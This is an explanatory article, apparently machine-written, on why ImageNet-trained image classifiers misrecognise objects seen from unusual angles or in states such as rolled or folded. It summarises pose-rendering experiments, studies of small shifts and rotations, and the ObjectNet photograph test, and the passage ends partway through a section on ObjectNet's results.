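# Why ImageNet-trained image classifiers fail on unusual views and states of common objects

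## What counts as an unusual view or state, and why is it outside the training data?

An ImageNet classifier is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million labelled pictures to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes, such as "umbrella", "laptop" or "fire engine". These classifiers name most objects correctly in ordinary photographs, but they often fail when the same objects lie on their side, have a rarely photographed surface facing the camera, or are closed, folded or crumpled.

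Photographs of the same umbrella can have almost nothing in common in outline or visible surfaces, even though "umbrella" is the correct label for each. One photograph, taken from across the street, shows a pedestrian holding the umbrella open in the rain, with its dome, shaft and handle visible. Another, taken from directly below the open canopy, shows a disc with ribs running out from its centre and the shaft foreshortened to a dot. A third shows the umbrella rolled up on a hallway floor, where it looks like a thin rod with a hook at one end.

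These views and states are common in daily life but rare in photographs, which are all the network has to learn from. People see the underside of an umbrella whenever they hold one up in the rain, and most umbrellas spend most of their time rolled up.

### What a convolutional network computes

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network passes that grid through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the input. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights match a slanting edge gives a high output wherever such an edge lies. Each layer has many filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their outputs. Early filters typically respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures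 and larger patterns such as a wheel. The last layer produces 1,000 scores $s_1, \dots, s_{1000}$, one per class, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Training starts from random weights. For each picture, the training program computes $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this number. No step uses a three-dimensional model of the object. If every umbrella in the training pictures is side-on, training never directly rewards a high "umbrella" score for an umbrella seen end-on, which looks like a ribbed disc. The network may still produce one if the patterns it learned from side views generalize well enough.

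Convolution slides the same filter across the whole picture, so an umbrella on the left produces much the same filter outputs as one on the right, only in a different place. This gives the network some tolerance to shifts, but *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reports that position still affects accuracy, especially near the edge of the picture. Ordinary convolution does not provide similar tolerance to rotation. A filter that matches a vertical edge does not match a horizontal one, so the network has to learn a filter for each.

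### The task and its scoring

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the 2012 version of the dataset, which became the standard one. It has 1,281,167 training pictures (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. No class contains another, and some are very narrow, including 120 dog breeds.

Every picture carries exactly one label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring class is that label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest. In the organisers' notation, let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if the $j$-th guess for picture $i$ is right and 1 if it is wrong. The top-5 error over $N$ pictures is then

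$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j \le 5} d_{ij}$$

If a network shown the rolled umbrella ranks "crutch" first, "broom" second and "umbrella" third, its answer is wrong under top-1 scoring but correct under top-5.

The organisers allowed five guesses because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and nothing in the picture shows which of the two the label names. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people re-annotate 10,000 of the validation pictures and found objects from more than one class in over a fifth of them. Top-1 accuracy on those pictures was more than 10% lower for every model they tried, but most of that gap vanished when they accepted the label of any object present. Top-5 scoring is too lenient on pictures with a single object, because it allows four wrong guesses. Both faults can distort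 scores on unusual views. For example, a cluttered room can lower top-1 accuracy even if the angle has no effect.

Progress on the task was fast. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (the first win for a convolutional network), 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, against roughly 5% for a trained person. But the organisers gathered the test pictures by the same method as the training pictures, so these figures only measure error on pictures gathered that way.

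### How the pictures got into ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced the method in *ImageNet*. They took concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning, and searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the parent concept ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave over 10,000 candidate pictures per concept on average, but most were wrong because only about one in ten image search results was accurate at the time.

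Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then filtered the candidate pictures. Each worker read the definition of a concept and marked the pictures in a set that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and a difficult concept such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes in agreement than "cat" did. An independent check of 80 concepts found that 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct.

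The search query fixed the label in advance, and the workers only confirmed or rejected it. Tsipras and colleagues trace many labelling errors to this design. Workers also could not add pictures, so a view that the search engines never returned for "umbrella" could not enter the dataset. A picture from an odd angle might also have been rejected because too few workers could tell what it showed. This last effect is a guess from the voting rule, and the instruction to accept objects regardless of clutter and occlusion would have made such rejections slightly less likely. The 99.7% figure measures whether the accepted pictures contain umbrellas, not how varied the views are, so a thousand umbrellas all photographed from the front would score 100%.

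Deng and colleagues wanted ImageNet's pictures to vary in several ways, including viewpoint and pose. To test for variety, they averaged all the pictures of a concept and measured the compressed size of the result, reasoning that varied pictures would average to a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file. By this measure, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an older dataset, on four kinds of mammal. This is evidence of diversity, but it doesn't show how much viewpoints varied, because changes in background and position also blur the average. A dataset could also be more varied than Caltech101 and still lack many viewpoints.

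### Canonical views

Psychologists had known for decades that people prefer some views of an object to others. Blanz, Tarr and colleagues (1996), in *What object attributes determine canonical views?*, credit the term "canonical view" to Palmer, Rosch and Chase (1981). In that earlier study, people rated photographs of familiar objects from twelve angles, described the view that came to mind when they heard an object's name, and photographed the objects themselves. They tended to favor the same views in all three tasks, and they also named objects faster from those views. Blanz and colleagues then let 64 people turn 3D models freely on a screen and pick the view they would put in a brochure. Their choices clustered tightly. For instance, most people showed the cow obliquely, from only slightly above the ground.

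For image classifiers, the relevant canonical view is the orientation and angle from which people usually photograph an object. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss tested whether the views people prefer in the laboratory are also common in web images. They searched Google for twelve of Palmer's objects and sorted the results by view, using 400 pictures for four of the objects and 100 for each of the rest. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view was the canonical one or its mirror image. For the horse, it was the view ranked second in Palmer's ratings. They also analyzed ImageNet's pictures with an automatic method and again found preferred views, usually the canonical ones.

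Mezuman and Weiss's study is the best direct evidence that ImageNet leans towards typical views, but it identifies only the most common view of a class and doesn't show how rare the others are. They also found that the most common view in photographs is often not the one people see most in daily life. For example, people mostly look down on dogs but photograph them at dog height. The underside of an umbrella is another view that people see often but photograph less.

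How evenly photographs cover an object's possible views depends on the class and on the direction of rotation. In three collections of car and aircraft photographs, *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) found pictures from all around the vehicle, but few from well above or below and few with the vehicle tilted. *OOWL500* (2021) contrasts trees, which people photograph from every side, with dogs, which they tend to photograph in close-ups of the face. According to *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand upright on tables. The paper's networks stopped recognizing these objects whenever someone tilted them away from the vertical.

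### Pose and the three rotations

Pose is an object's position and orientation relative to the camera. It takes six numbers to specify, three for location and three for rotation, and Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet3D*, recorded all six for more than 86,000 objects in ImageNet pictures. (They measure rotation from a "canonical pose", which is a zero point they chose for each category. It need not be the view that photographers prefer.)

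The three rotations take their names from aviation. If an upright object is straight in front of the camera, yaw turns it about a vertical axis, pitch tips it towards or away from the camera, and roll turns it about the line of sight, like the hand of a clock. *ObjectNet3D* (Xiang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes the same rotations in terms of the camera, as azimuth (how far round the object the camera stands), elevation (how high it stands) and in-plane rotation.

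Roll is an in-plane rotation, which turns the object's image but keeps the same surfaces in view. When the open umbrella is rolled by 90 degrees, the dome, shaft and handle are all still visible, but sideways. Yaw and pitch are out-of-plane rotations, or rotations in depth, which bring some surfaces into view and hide others. When the umbrella is pitched by 90 degrees so that its inside faces the camera, the camera sees the ribbed disc instead of the dome. Moving the camera underneath the umbrella produces the same outline as tipping the umbrella, but changes the background from a street to the sky.

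Whether a rotation is in-plane or in depth depends on how the object turns relative to the camera, not the ground. When a car tips onto its side, a camera in front of it records an in-plane rotation, with the same bonnet and headlights turned by 90 degrees. A camera beside the car records a rotation in depth, because the roof or underbody now faces it.

### Object states

*Detecting Object States vs Detecting Objects* (2021) defines an object's state as its condition at a particular moment. Some states exclude each other, such as open and closed, while others can occur together, as when a glass is both open and full. For recognition, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a state is a condition that changes an object's form without changing what the object is. Folded and unfolded are states in this sense, but full and empty mostly are not. *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?*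 (2025), a survey, also lists orientation as a state, but it is useful to keep view and state separate. An open umbrella has the same shape from every view, however strange, whereas rolling it up changes its shape.

Two kinds of state come up repeatedly. A dormant state is the form an object takes when nobody is using it, such as a rolled umbrella or a shut laptop. In a collapsed state, the object has lost its usual shape, such as a deflated ball or a crumpled shirt. These terms are descriptive rather than established technical categories, and an object can be both dormant and collapsed, like an air mattress packed away in a cupboard.

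There is far less evidence about states than about views, partly because states are harder to measure. Pose can be described with angles, but a crumpled shirt has no comparable set of measurements. Xiang and colleagues measured pose in about 90,000 pictures by fitting a rigid 3D shape to each object and reading off the angles. They left out deformable objects because the shape itself would have had to bend, and Ma and colleagues also kept to rigid categories. *A Dataset and Framework for Learning State-invariant Object Representations* (2024) notes that pose has received much attention, while changes of state can alter an object's appearance even more confusingly. The claim that ImageNet contains few rolled umbrellas therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what people choose to photograph, rather than on measurements like those of the angles of cars.

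The effect of an object's state is also hard to isolate. The umbrella on the hallway floor is rolled up, lying down, and indoors. If a classifier labels it a crutch, any of these three conditions could be the cause.

### Known classes, unknown classes and doctored pictures

An out-of-distribution image differs systematically from the training images. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of difference. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of images $x$ changes, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the correct label $y$ for any given image stays the same, so $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. In a *semantic shift*, the test images belong to classes that were absent from training.

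The umbrella seen from below is an example of covariate shift, because the correct label is still among the 1,000 classes and the network should give it. Researchers create such shifts by rendering 3D models at chosen angles or by having people photograph household objects in set positions, as they did for the ObjectNet test set. In a semantic shift, none of the 1,000 labels is correct, and a good system should decline to choose one. Yang and colleagues collected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes outside the 1,000 to test whether systems do this.

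Adversarial examples are also a separate problem. An attacker takes an ordinary picture that the network classifies correctly and changes its pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, in whatever way most raises the score of a wrong class. The object keeps its usual view and state, so an umbrella is still open, upright and in the rain. Unusual views occur in unedited photographs, with no attacker involved.

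The covariate-shift definition assumes that the label can still be determined from the image, which isn't true at some angles. A rolled umbrella pointing straight at the camera looks like a small dark circle, and nobody could name it with confidence. We learn little about a classifier from its wrong answer on such an image, so a fair test of unusual views has to check that people can still recognise the object.

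## How much of an object's range of poses can an ImageNet classifier recognise?

People don't photograph objects from every angle, but researchers can produce the missing views with a renderer, a program that draws a 3D model from any chosen position. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used one to draw 30 familiar objects in random poses. For the median object, a standard ImageNet classifier gave the correct label in only 3.09% of the pictures. That figure depends heavily on how they chose the poses, especially how far away they placed the objects.

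### The objects and the renderer

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each showing an object that belongs to an ImageNet class and that a self-driving car might encounter. Twenty are vehicles, such as a school bus and a jeep. The rest include a traffic light, a German shepherd and an umbrella. The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google with a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet.

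A low score could mean only that the renderings look unlike photographs, so the researchers first rendered each object upright in 36 ordinary views, from twelve directions at each of three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these images correctly, and the correct label was among its top five for 96.9%. The researchers also compared 56 real photographs with renderings that had the same pose and background. The network's top label was the same for both images in 71.43% of the pairs.

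The renderings are therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for photographs. The 83.23% figure is high partly because Alcorn and colleagues kept only 3D models that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. It still shows that the network could name these particular objects in ordinary views.

### Accuracy over random poses

In the main test, a program rendered each object in a million poses under each of three lighting levels. It drew yaw, pitch and roll at random from the full 360 degrees, chose a random depth, and placed the object's centre anywhere in the frame. The background was a plain colour, the average of all ImageNet pixels, so it gave no clues such as a street or sky.

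Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, and the mean over the 30 objects works out at 7.1%. All eight objects below 1% are vehicles. Several are similar to others among the 1,000 classes, such as the minivan and the "beach wagon" (an estate car), so the classifier probably made some of these errors by choosing a similar vehicle.

Inception-v3 labelled one rendering of the school bus "punching bag" with a probability that rounds to 1. Across the 30 objects, its wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 classes, and 797 of those classes appeared at least once with a probability of at least 0.7. These counts are less surprising given that there were three million pictures per object and a label had to appear only once to be counted. The network was also usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for correct answers.

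### How small were the objects?

An object's image shrinks as the object moves away. If $\theta$ is half the camera's angle of view, the frame covers a width of $2d\tan\theta$ at distance $d$. An object of width $w$ therefore fills this fraction of the frame's width:

$$\frac{w}{2d\tan\theta} \approx 3.46\,\frac{w}{d} \qquad (\theta = 8.213^\circ)$$

The width of the image falls in proportion to $1/d$ and its area in proportion to $1/d^2$.

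The supplement to the published version, *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), gives the camera's position only for a second renderer, which Alcorn and colleagues used in a smaller experiment. That camera was at 16 on the depth axis and the objects were between −14 and 14, so they were 2 to 30 units away. The main renderer placed objects between −28 and 0, a range of the same length. If its camera was 2 units in front of the nearest depth, its objects were also 2 to 30 units away. The ordinary views in the 83.23% check used distances of only 4, 6 and 8 units.

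The table follows an object that exactly spans the frame at distance 4. Inception-v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide.

| Distance | Width in pixels | Area relative to distance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 299 | 100% |
| 8 | 150 | 25% |
| 16 | 75 | 6% |
| 30 | 40 | 2% |

The program drew depths evenly, so with distances from 2 to 30, 22/28 or 79% of the pictures showed the object farther away than any picture in the check. The exact camera position matters little. Even a camera right at the near end of the range would give 20/28, or 71%, and one farther back would give more than 79%. (This assumes that both tests drew the models at the same scale.)

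Close objects, by contrast, were often partly outside the frame, because only their centres had to lie inside it. An object half as wide and half as tall as the frame fits completely only if its centre falls in the middle half of the frame both horizontally and vertically, which happens in a quarter of placements.

The 3.09% is an accuracy over a particular mixture of rotations, distances and croppings, so it doesn't mean that the network recognises a bus from only 3% of directions. Alcorn and colleagues found that correct answers clustered at short distances. Limiting the range to shorter distances would almost certainly have raised the figure.

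### The effect of rotation alone

But distance can't explain most of the failures. Alcorn and colleagues also tested the network on fifteen four-wheeled vehicles, keeping them centred in the frame near the close end of the depth range and changing only pitch and roll. In 83% of the poses, the network mislabelled all fifteen.

For each object, another experiment took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly, then redrew one of the six parameters 100 times while keeping the other five fixed. The table gives the median failure rate after redrawing and the median size of the smallest change that produced a wrong label, both across objects.

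| Parameter changed | Failure rate | Smallest change causing failure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

At a distance where it had just recognised the object, the network kept the right label about 17% of the time when only the pitch changed, and 31% when only the yaw changed. This fits the bias in the training pictures described earlier, since photographers take pictures of cars from many sides but rarely of cars tipped over.

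The starting poses were random ones that the network classified correctly, and many may already have been close to failing. A rotation of 8 degrees would therefore not necessarily make the network misclassify a bus photographed squarely from the front. However, 100 random values around a circle lie 3.6 degrees apart on average, so a finer search might have found smaller changes that also caused failures.

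Balls are a useful comparison because they look much the same from every side, so random poses mainly change their size and position. Under the same sampling procedure, Inception-v3 mislabelled three soccer balls only 4%, 4% and 5% of the time, so being small or off-centre is evidently not enough to make an object unrecognisable to it. But a soccer ball's pattern may remain clearer at small sizes than a jeep's details do, and the model mislabelled a volleyball 47% of the time and a ping-pong ball 48%. Many of those errors were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball.

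Alcorn and colleagues sampled poses by drawing each of the three rotation angles evenly, which doesn't cover orientations evenly. With the order of rotations they used, a third of the samples have a pitch within 30 degrees of vertical, against about 13% if every orientation were equally likely. A bus that starts out facing the camera stands nearly on its nose or tail in these poses, so the test gives extra weight to some very strange views.

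The more serious weakness is the lack of a human baseline. Alcorn and colleagues say people can recognise many of the mislabelled pictures, but they didn't measure how many. They also call labelling an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". A person might also fail to name a jeep that is 40 pixels wide and seen from underneath, and some of the 97% must be such pictures.

### Searching for a chosen wrong label

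Random sampling estimates how often the network fails. Alcorn and colleagues also tested how easily a search could find a pose that produces one particular wrong label. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the six numbers that fix the pose, $R(\mathbf{w})$ the rendered picture, and $f_t$ the probability that the network assigns to a wrong class $t$. The search looks for

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}} f_t(R(\mathbf{w}))$$

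The object's shape, surface and lighting stay fixed.

One way to search is to try random poses and keep the best. Another is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pose a little in the direction that most reduces the loss $L = -\log f_t$. An ordinary renderer gives no formula for that direction, so they estimated it by finite differences. The program renders the object with one parameter nudged up and again with it nudged down, and compares the losses:

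$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{L(w_i + h/2) - L(w_i - h/2)}{h}, \qquad h = 0.001$$

For each object, the targets were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often. Random search, concentrated on the two most promising depths, produced the target label in a median of 78% of attempts, with a median target-label probability of 0.29. Gradient descent raised these medians to 92% and 0.41.

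Gradient descent used more computation than random search, though. Both methods ran for 100 steps, but each gradient step took 18 renderings, two for each of nine parameters, while a step of random search took one. There were nine parameters because the program stored each angle as a sine and a cosine. Alcorn and colleagues also tried a renderer that supplies its own gradients, but it reached only 32%, apparently because those gradients were noisy.

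The success of random search is the more important result for everyday use. Wrong labels are common enough among the poses that random search can find a pose that gets a specific wrong label, at least when the classifier often gives the object that label.

### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

To test whether the failures were specific to Inception-v3, Alcorn and colleagues gave two other ImageNet classifiers pictures that it had mislabelled. For each object, they used 1,350 pictures in which Inception-v3 had given the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 challenge, mislabelled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, mislabelled 99.4%.

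These numbers are weak evidence that the networks share specific blind spots, because AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of *random* poses of the same objects in a separate test and so would have failed on nearly any selection. The networks' agreement on wrong labels is stronger evidence. When AlexNet was wrong, it chose the same label as Inception-v3 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50, when wrong, did so 27.7% of the time. Both rates are far above chance, since 999 wrong labels were available. All three networks date from 2016 or earlier. A later study, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), compares 38 networks, including newer designs.

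YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box. It was trained on MS COCO, a different collection of photographs with only 80 broad classes, such as "car" and "truck". Alcorn and colleagues tested it on the 13 objects that it detected well in ordinary views, where it was right 93.80% of the time. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled and 19% of those that Inception-v3 had confidently labelled correctly.

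YOLOv3's broad classes help to answer the objection that a classifier's errors may only be near misses between similar classes. The model only had to label the moving van a "truck", but it did so in just 1.11% of the difficult poses. For the umbrella, it was correct in 67.19%.

### Retraining on the failures

If rare poses are missing from the training pictures, adding them should help. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on ImageNet plus 1,300 misclassified renderings of each of the 30 objects. They then tested it on new random poses of those objects and of seven unseen objects from the same classes.

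| Objects | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| The 7 held out | 99.81% | 89.2% |

The network learned to recognise the particular school bus from any side, but this carried over only slightly to another school bus. The set-up made a shortcut easy. The renderings went into 30 new classes, all with the same plain background, so the network could use the background to tell them from photographs and then rely on any surface detail that separated 30 objects. (An answer counted as correct if it named either the new class or the original one.)

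Because each class had only one 3D model, the network also could not learn which features school buses share when seen from below. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network can memorise one object's poses, but it provides little evidence about how well training on hard viewpoints would work with many objects. Alcorn and colleagues expected better results with more 3D models, but no suitable public collection of realistic ones existed at the time.

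### Real photographs of the same failures

The failures also occur with real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs, five for each class, that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. It labelled one photograph of an overturned school bus "snowplow" with a probability of 0.92. They then posed their own 3D models to match. The network mislabelled 98.3% of the renderings that matched photographs of unusual views, but correctly labelled about 45% of those that matched photographs resembling ordinary ImageNet pictures.

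This contrast suggests that the unusual pose caused many of the failures, since its effect carried over to a different object of the same class, while the effects of other causes of error often did not. But Inception-v3 fails on most unusual poses of these models anyway, which weakens the inference. The researchers also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles and extracted frames that the network mislabelled. Both collections include only failures by design, so they show that such photographs exist but not how common they are.

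### Small shifts and rotations of flat pictures

Alcorn and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The training pictures may omit most poses, or the networks may be fragile even near the poses they were trained on. Researchers can test for fragility without 3D models by slightly shifting or rotating ordinary photographs. These changes reveal no new surfaces of the object, so unfamiliar surfaces can't explain any resulting errors.

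Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, turned ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They measured accuracy in two ways. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, let $T_\delta(x)$ be the picture after a change $\delta$. Average accuracy is the probability that the network $f$ is right after a random change. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as correct only if the network is right after every change tried:

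$$A_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{x,\delta}\big[f(T_\delta(x)) = y\big], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{x}\big[f(T_\delta(x)) = y \text{ for all } \delta\big]$$

The search for the worst case covered a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 rotation angles, or 775 combinations. The network, a ResNet-50, scored 76.0% on the unchanged pictures.

| Changes allowed | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
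|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotations only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
| Both | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Random changes lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, so ordinary tilting and poor framing do moderate damage. The 31.4% comes from a much harsher test, which counts a picture as misclassified if the network fails on any of 775 changes. Taking the worst of only ten random changes still lowered accuracy to 47.8%. Losing the edges of the picture did not cause these drops. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and a network retrained on bordered pictures did even worse, with 46.6% accuracy on average and 15.4% in the worst case.

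Adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures raised worst-case accuracy only slightly, to 32.9%, and cut accuracy on unchanged pictures to 66.0%. A method that generated ten random versions of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss took more computation but worked better. It raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss of accuracy on unchanged pictures. Also taking a majority vote of the network's predictions on several random versions of each test picture raised worst-case accuracy to 56%.

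Much smaller changes can also alter a classifier's prediction. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved pictures by a single pixel and counted how often the network's top prediction changed. The rate reached about 30% for pictures shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed in a 224-pixel frame. When they cropped pictures the same way as in the networks' training, the rate was between 5% and 14% for the VGG16 and ResNet-50 versions they tabulated. A changed prediction isn't always a new error, because the original prediction may have been wrong.

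These changes occur because subsampling undermines the tolerance to shifts that convolution should give a network. A layer that subsamples keeps only some of its outputs, such as every second one, to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a dog's eye lies exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps the outputs at even positions, the response is kept when the eye is on an even pixel and lost when the eye moves one pixel over. Repeated subsampling multiplies the effect. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the subsampling factors multiply to 60, so only one shift in $60^2 = 3{,}600$ is guaranteed to leave the final result unchanged.

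Blurring the outputs before subsampling spreads each response over its neighbours, so less of it is lost. This would solve the problem in a purely linear network, but convolutional networks also set outputs below a threshold to zero, which can bring back the sharp differences that the blurring removed. Even in networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift changed the label about 15% of the time when the picture was small in the frame.

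Azulay and Weiss also found that networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in pictures like those they had trained on. They scored each test picture by its similarity to its ten nearest training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, but it changed the label of the least typical nearly 30% of the time. Size had a similar effect. The label changed about 10% of the time when the picture nearly filled the frame and about 30% of the time when it was 100 pixels wide. The effect of size makes it more likely that distance lowered the scores in Alcorn and colleagues' random poses.

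Models newer than these early networks are still sensitive in this way. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, gave a consistent answer less than 85% of the time after a random one-pixel shift, and less than 63% of the time after the worst one-pixel shift. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) finds that vision-language models, which take pictures and text together, still have trouble with rotated pictures, especially symbolic sketches, though they do well on real photographs.

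### Small changes of viewpoint

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks are fragile to small camera movements in three dimensions, as well as to flat shifts and rotations. They rendered about half a million pictures of plain, untextured objects from 11 categories and trained networks on them from scratch. They spread the camera positions evenly over every direction, so no viewpoint was rare in the training set.

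A ResNet-18 trained this way correctly labelled 75% of new pictures of the same objects. Madan and colleagues then started from correctly labelled pictures and searched nearby camera settings for a mistake. The search generates a batch of slightly different settings, keeps the ones on which the network does worst, and generates the next batch around them. It found a mistake in 71% of cases, after changing the camera's position by an average of 1.83% of its range. For a vision transformer, a newer design that processes a picture as a set of patches, the search succeeded in 85% of cases, with an average change of 1.34%.

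The mistakes also showed no clear pattern across camera positions, and the network did no worse on upside-down objects or rare angles. In Alcorn and colleagues' test, by contrast, the correct answers clustered around certain angles. So training on evenly spread views seems to remove the bias towards particular poses, but not to make the network's predictions stable between neighbouring poses.

It is uncertain how far this applies to ImageNet classifiers. A network that mislabels a quarter of its test pictures makes mistakes almost everywhere, so a thorough search will often find one nearby, and objects without colour or texture give it less information than photographs do. A ResNet-18 with pretraining was somewhat more robust, at 58%. Madan and colleagues did find similar failures near real ImageNet photographs, using a program that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different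 position. They presented these only as examples, without a failure rate, and discarded the blurred pictures that the program sometimes produced.

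## Do the failures appear in ordinary photographs?

Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of overturned buses that a classifier mislabelled, but they kept only the photographs it got wrong, so their collection can't show how often such errors occur. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected photographs for *ObjectNet* without selecting them by a classifier's answers. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, in poses that a program chose at random. ImageNet classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Other researchers have since disputed how much of that drop comes from the poses.

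### Photographs taken to instructions

The photographers were 5,982 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that also supplied ImageNet's annotators. Each worker saw short descriptions of ten objects and picked one that they had at home or asked for another ten. The program then randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object.

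Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the worker's phone showed an animated box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The box turned from an ordinary position to the requested one, then stayed over the camera image while the worker lined the object up with it. Workers almost never saw a picture of the object, because an example might have steered them towards similar-looking ones. They could get within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation, although some objects are much harder to turn than others. They had no instructions for keeping an upturned object in place, so some propped it up and others held it, sometimes with a hand covering part of it.

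The workers sent in 95,824 photographs. Barbu and colleagues checked each one by hand and discarded about 48%. Some came from places where many workers sat together, which would have repeated the same backgrounds, and others showed the wrong room. The largest group, 23% of the total, were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Most of these were very easy for classifiers. The pictures on the screens were presumably typical ones from the web, so using a phone camera doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make a classifier fail.

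The remaining 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, with about 160 per class. All are household objects that a person can safely pick up and turn, so ObjectNet has no cars, buses or trucks, whereas two-thirds of Alcorn and colleagues' 3D models were vehicles. ObjectNet also provides little evidence about object states, because the descriptions specified only a few, such as "laptop (open)" and "book (closed)", and workers chose how to fold clothes and towels. ObjectNet has no matching training set, and its licence forbids using the photographs to adjust any model.

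### The size of the drop

Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 are also among ImageNet's 1,000. Barbu and colleagues tested six leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on these shared classes: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L. Accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points for all six, under both top-1 and top-5 scoring. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. The networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap stayed about as wide. Later models with far larger training sets have narrowed it.

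Both sides of this comparison use the same 113 classes, which are only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of classes can't explain the drop. The 29% is also far above Inception-v3's 3.09% for the median object in Alcorn and colleagues' random renderings. The two tests used different objects and networks, but ObjectNet's photographs also usually show the object near the centre and mostly unobstructed, which makes them easier in that respect than the many renderings that showed it very small or cut off by the frame.

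Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 recognised 60–80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. Odd angles probably don't fully explain the failures on plates, because ImageNet's "plate" class comes from the WordNet entry for a main course served on a plate. An empty plate in a bedroom therefore differs from the training pictures in content as well as pose.

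People did much better, with Barbu and colleagues putting human accuracy at around 95% in a preliminary test with seven annotators. The photographs that people consistently got wrong showed either unusual specimens of the object or views that hid its shape. The result is evidence that people can recognise nearly all the test pictures, which Alcorn and colleagues lacked for their renderings. The 95% isn't fairly comparable with the 29%, though, because the annotators were asked which objects were present in the scene. If the labelled object is a kettle, an annotator who lists a kettle, a mug and a toaster is marked correct, while a classifier under top-1 scoring has to pick one of the three.

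### Gaps between rooms, rotations and camera angles

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the three conditions they randomised, because accuracy varied with each one. For ResNet-152, the gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 percentage points for background (four rooms), 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

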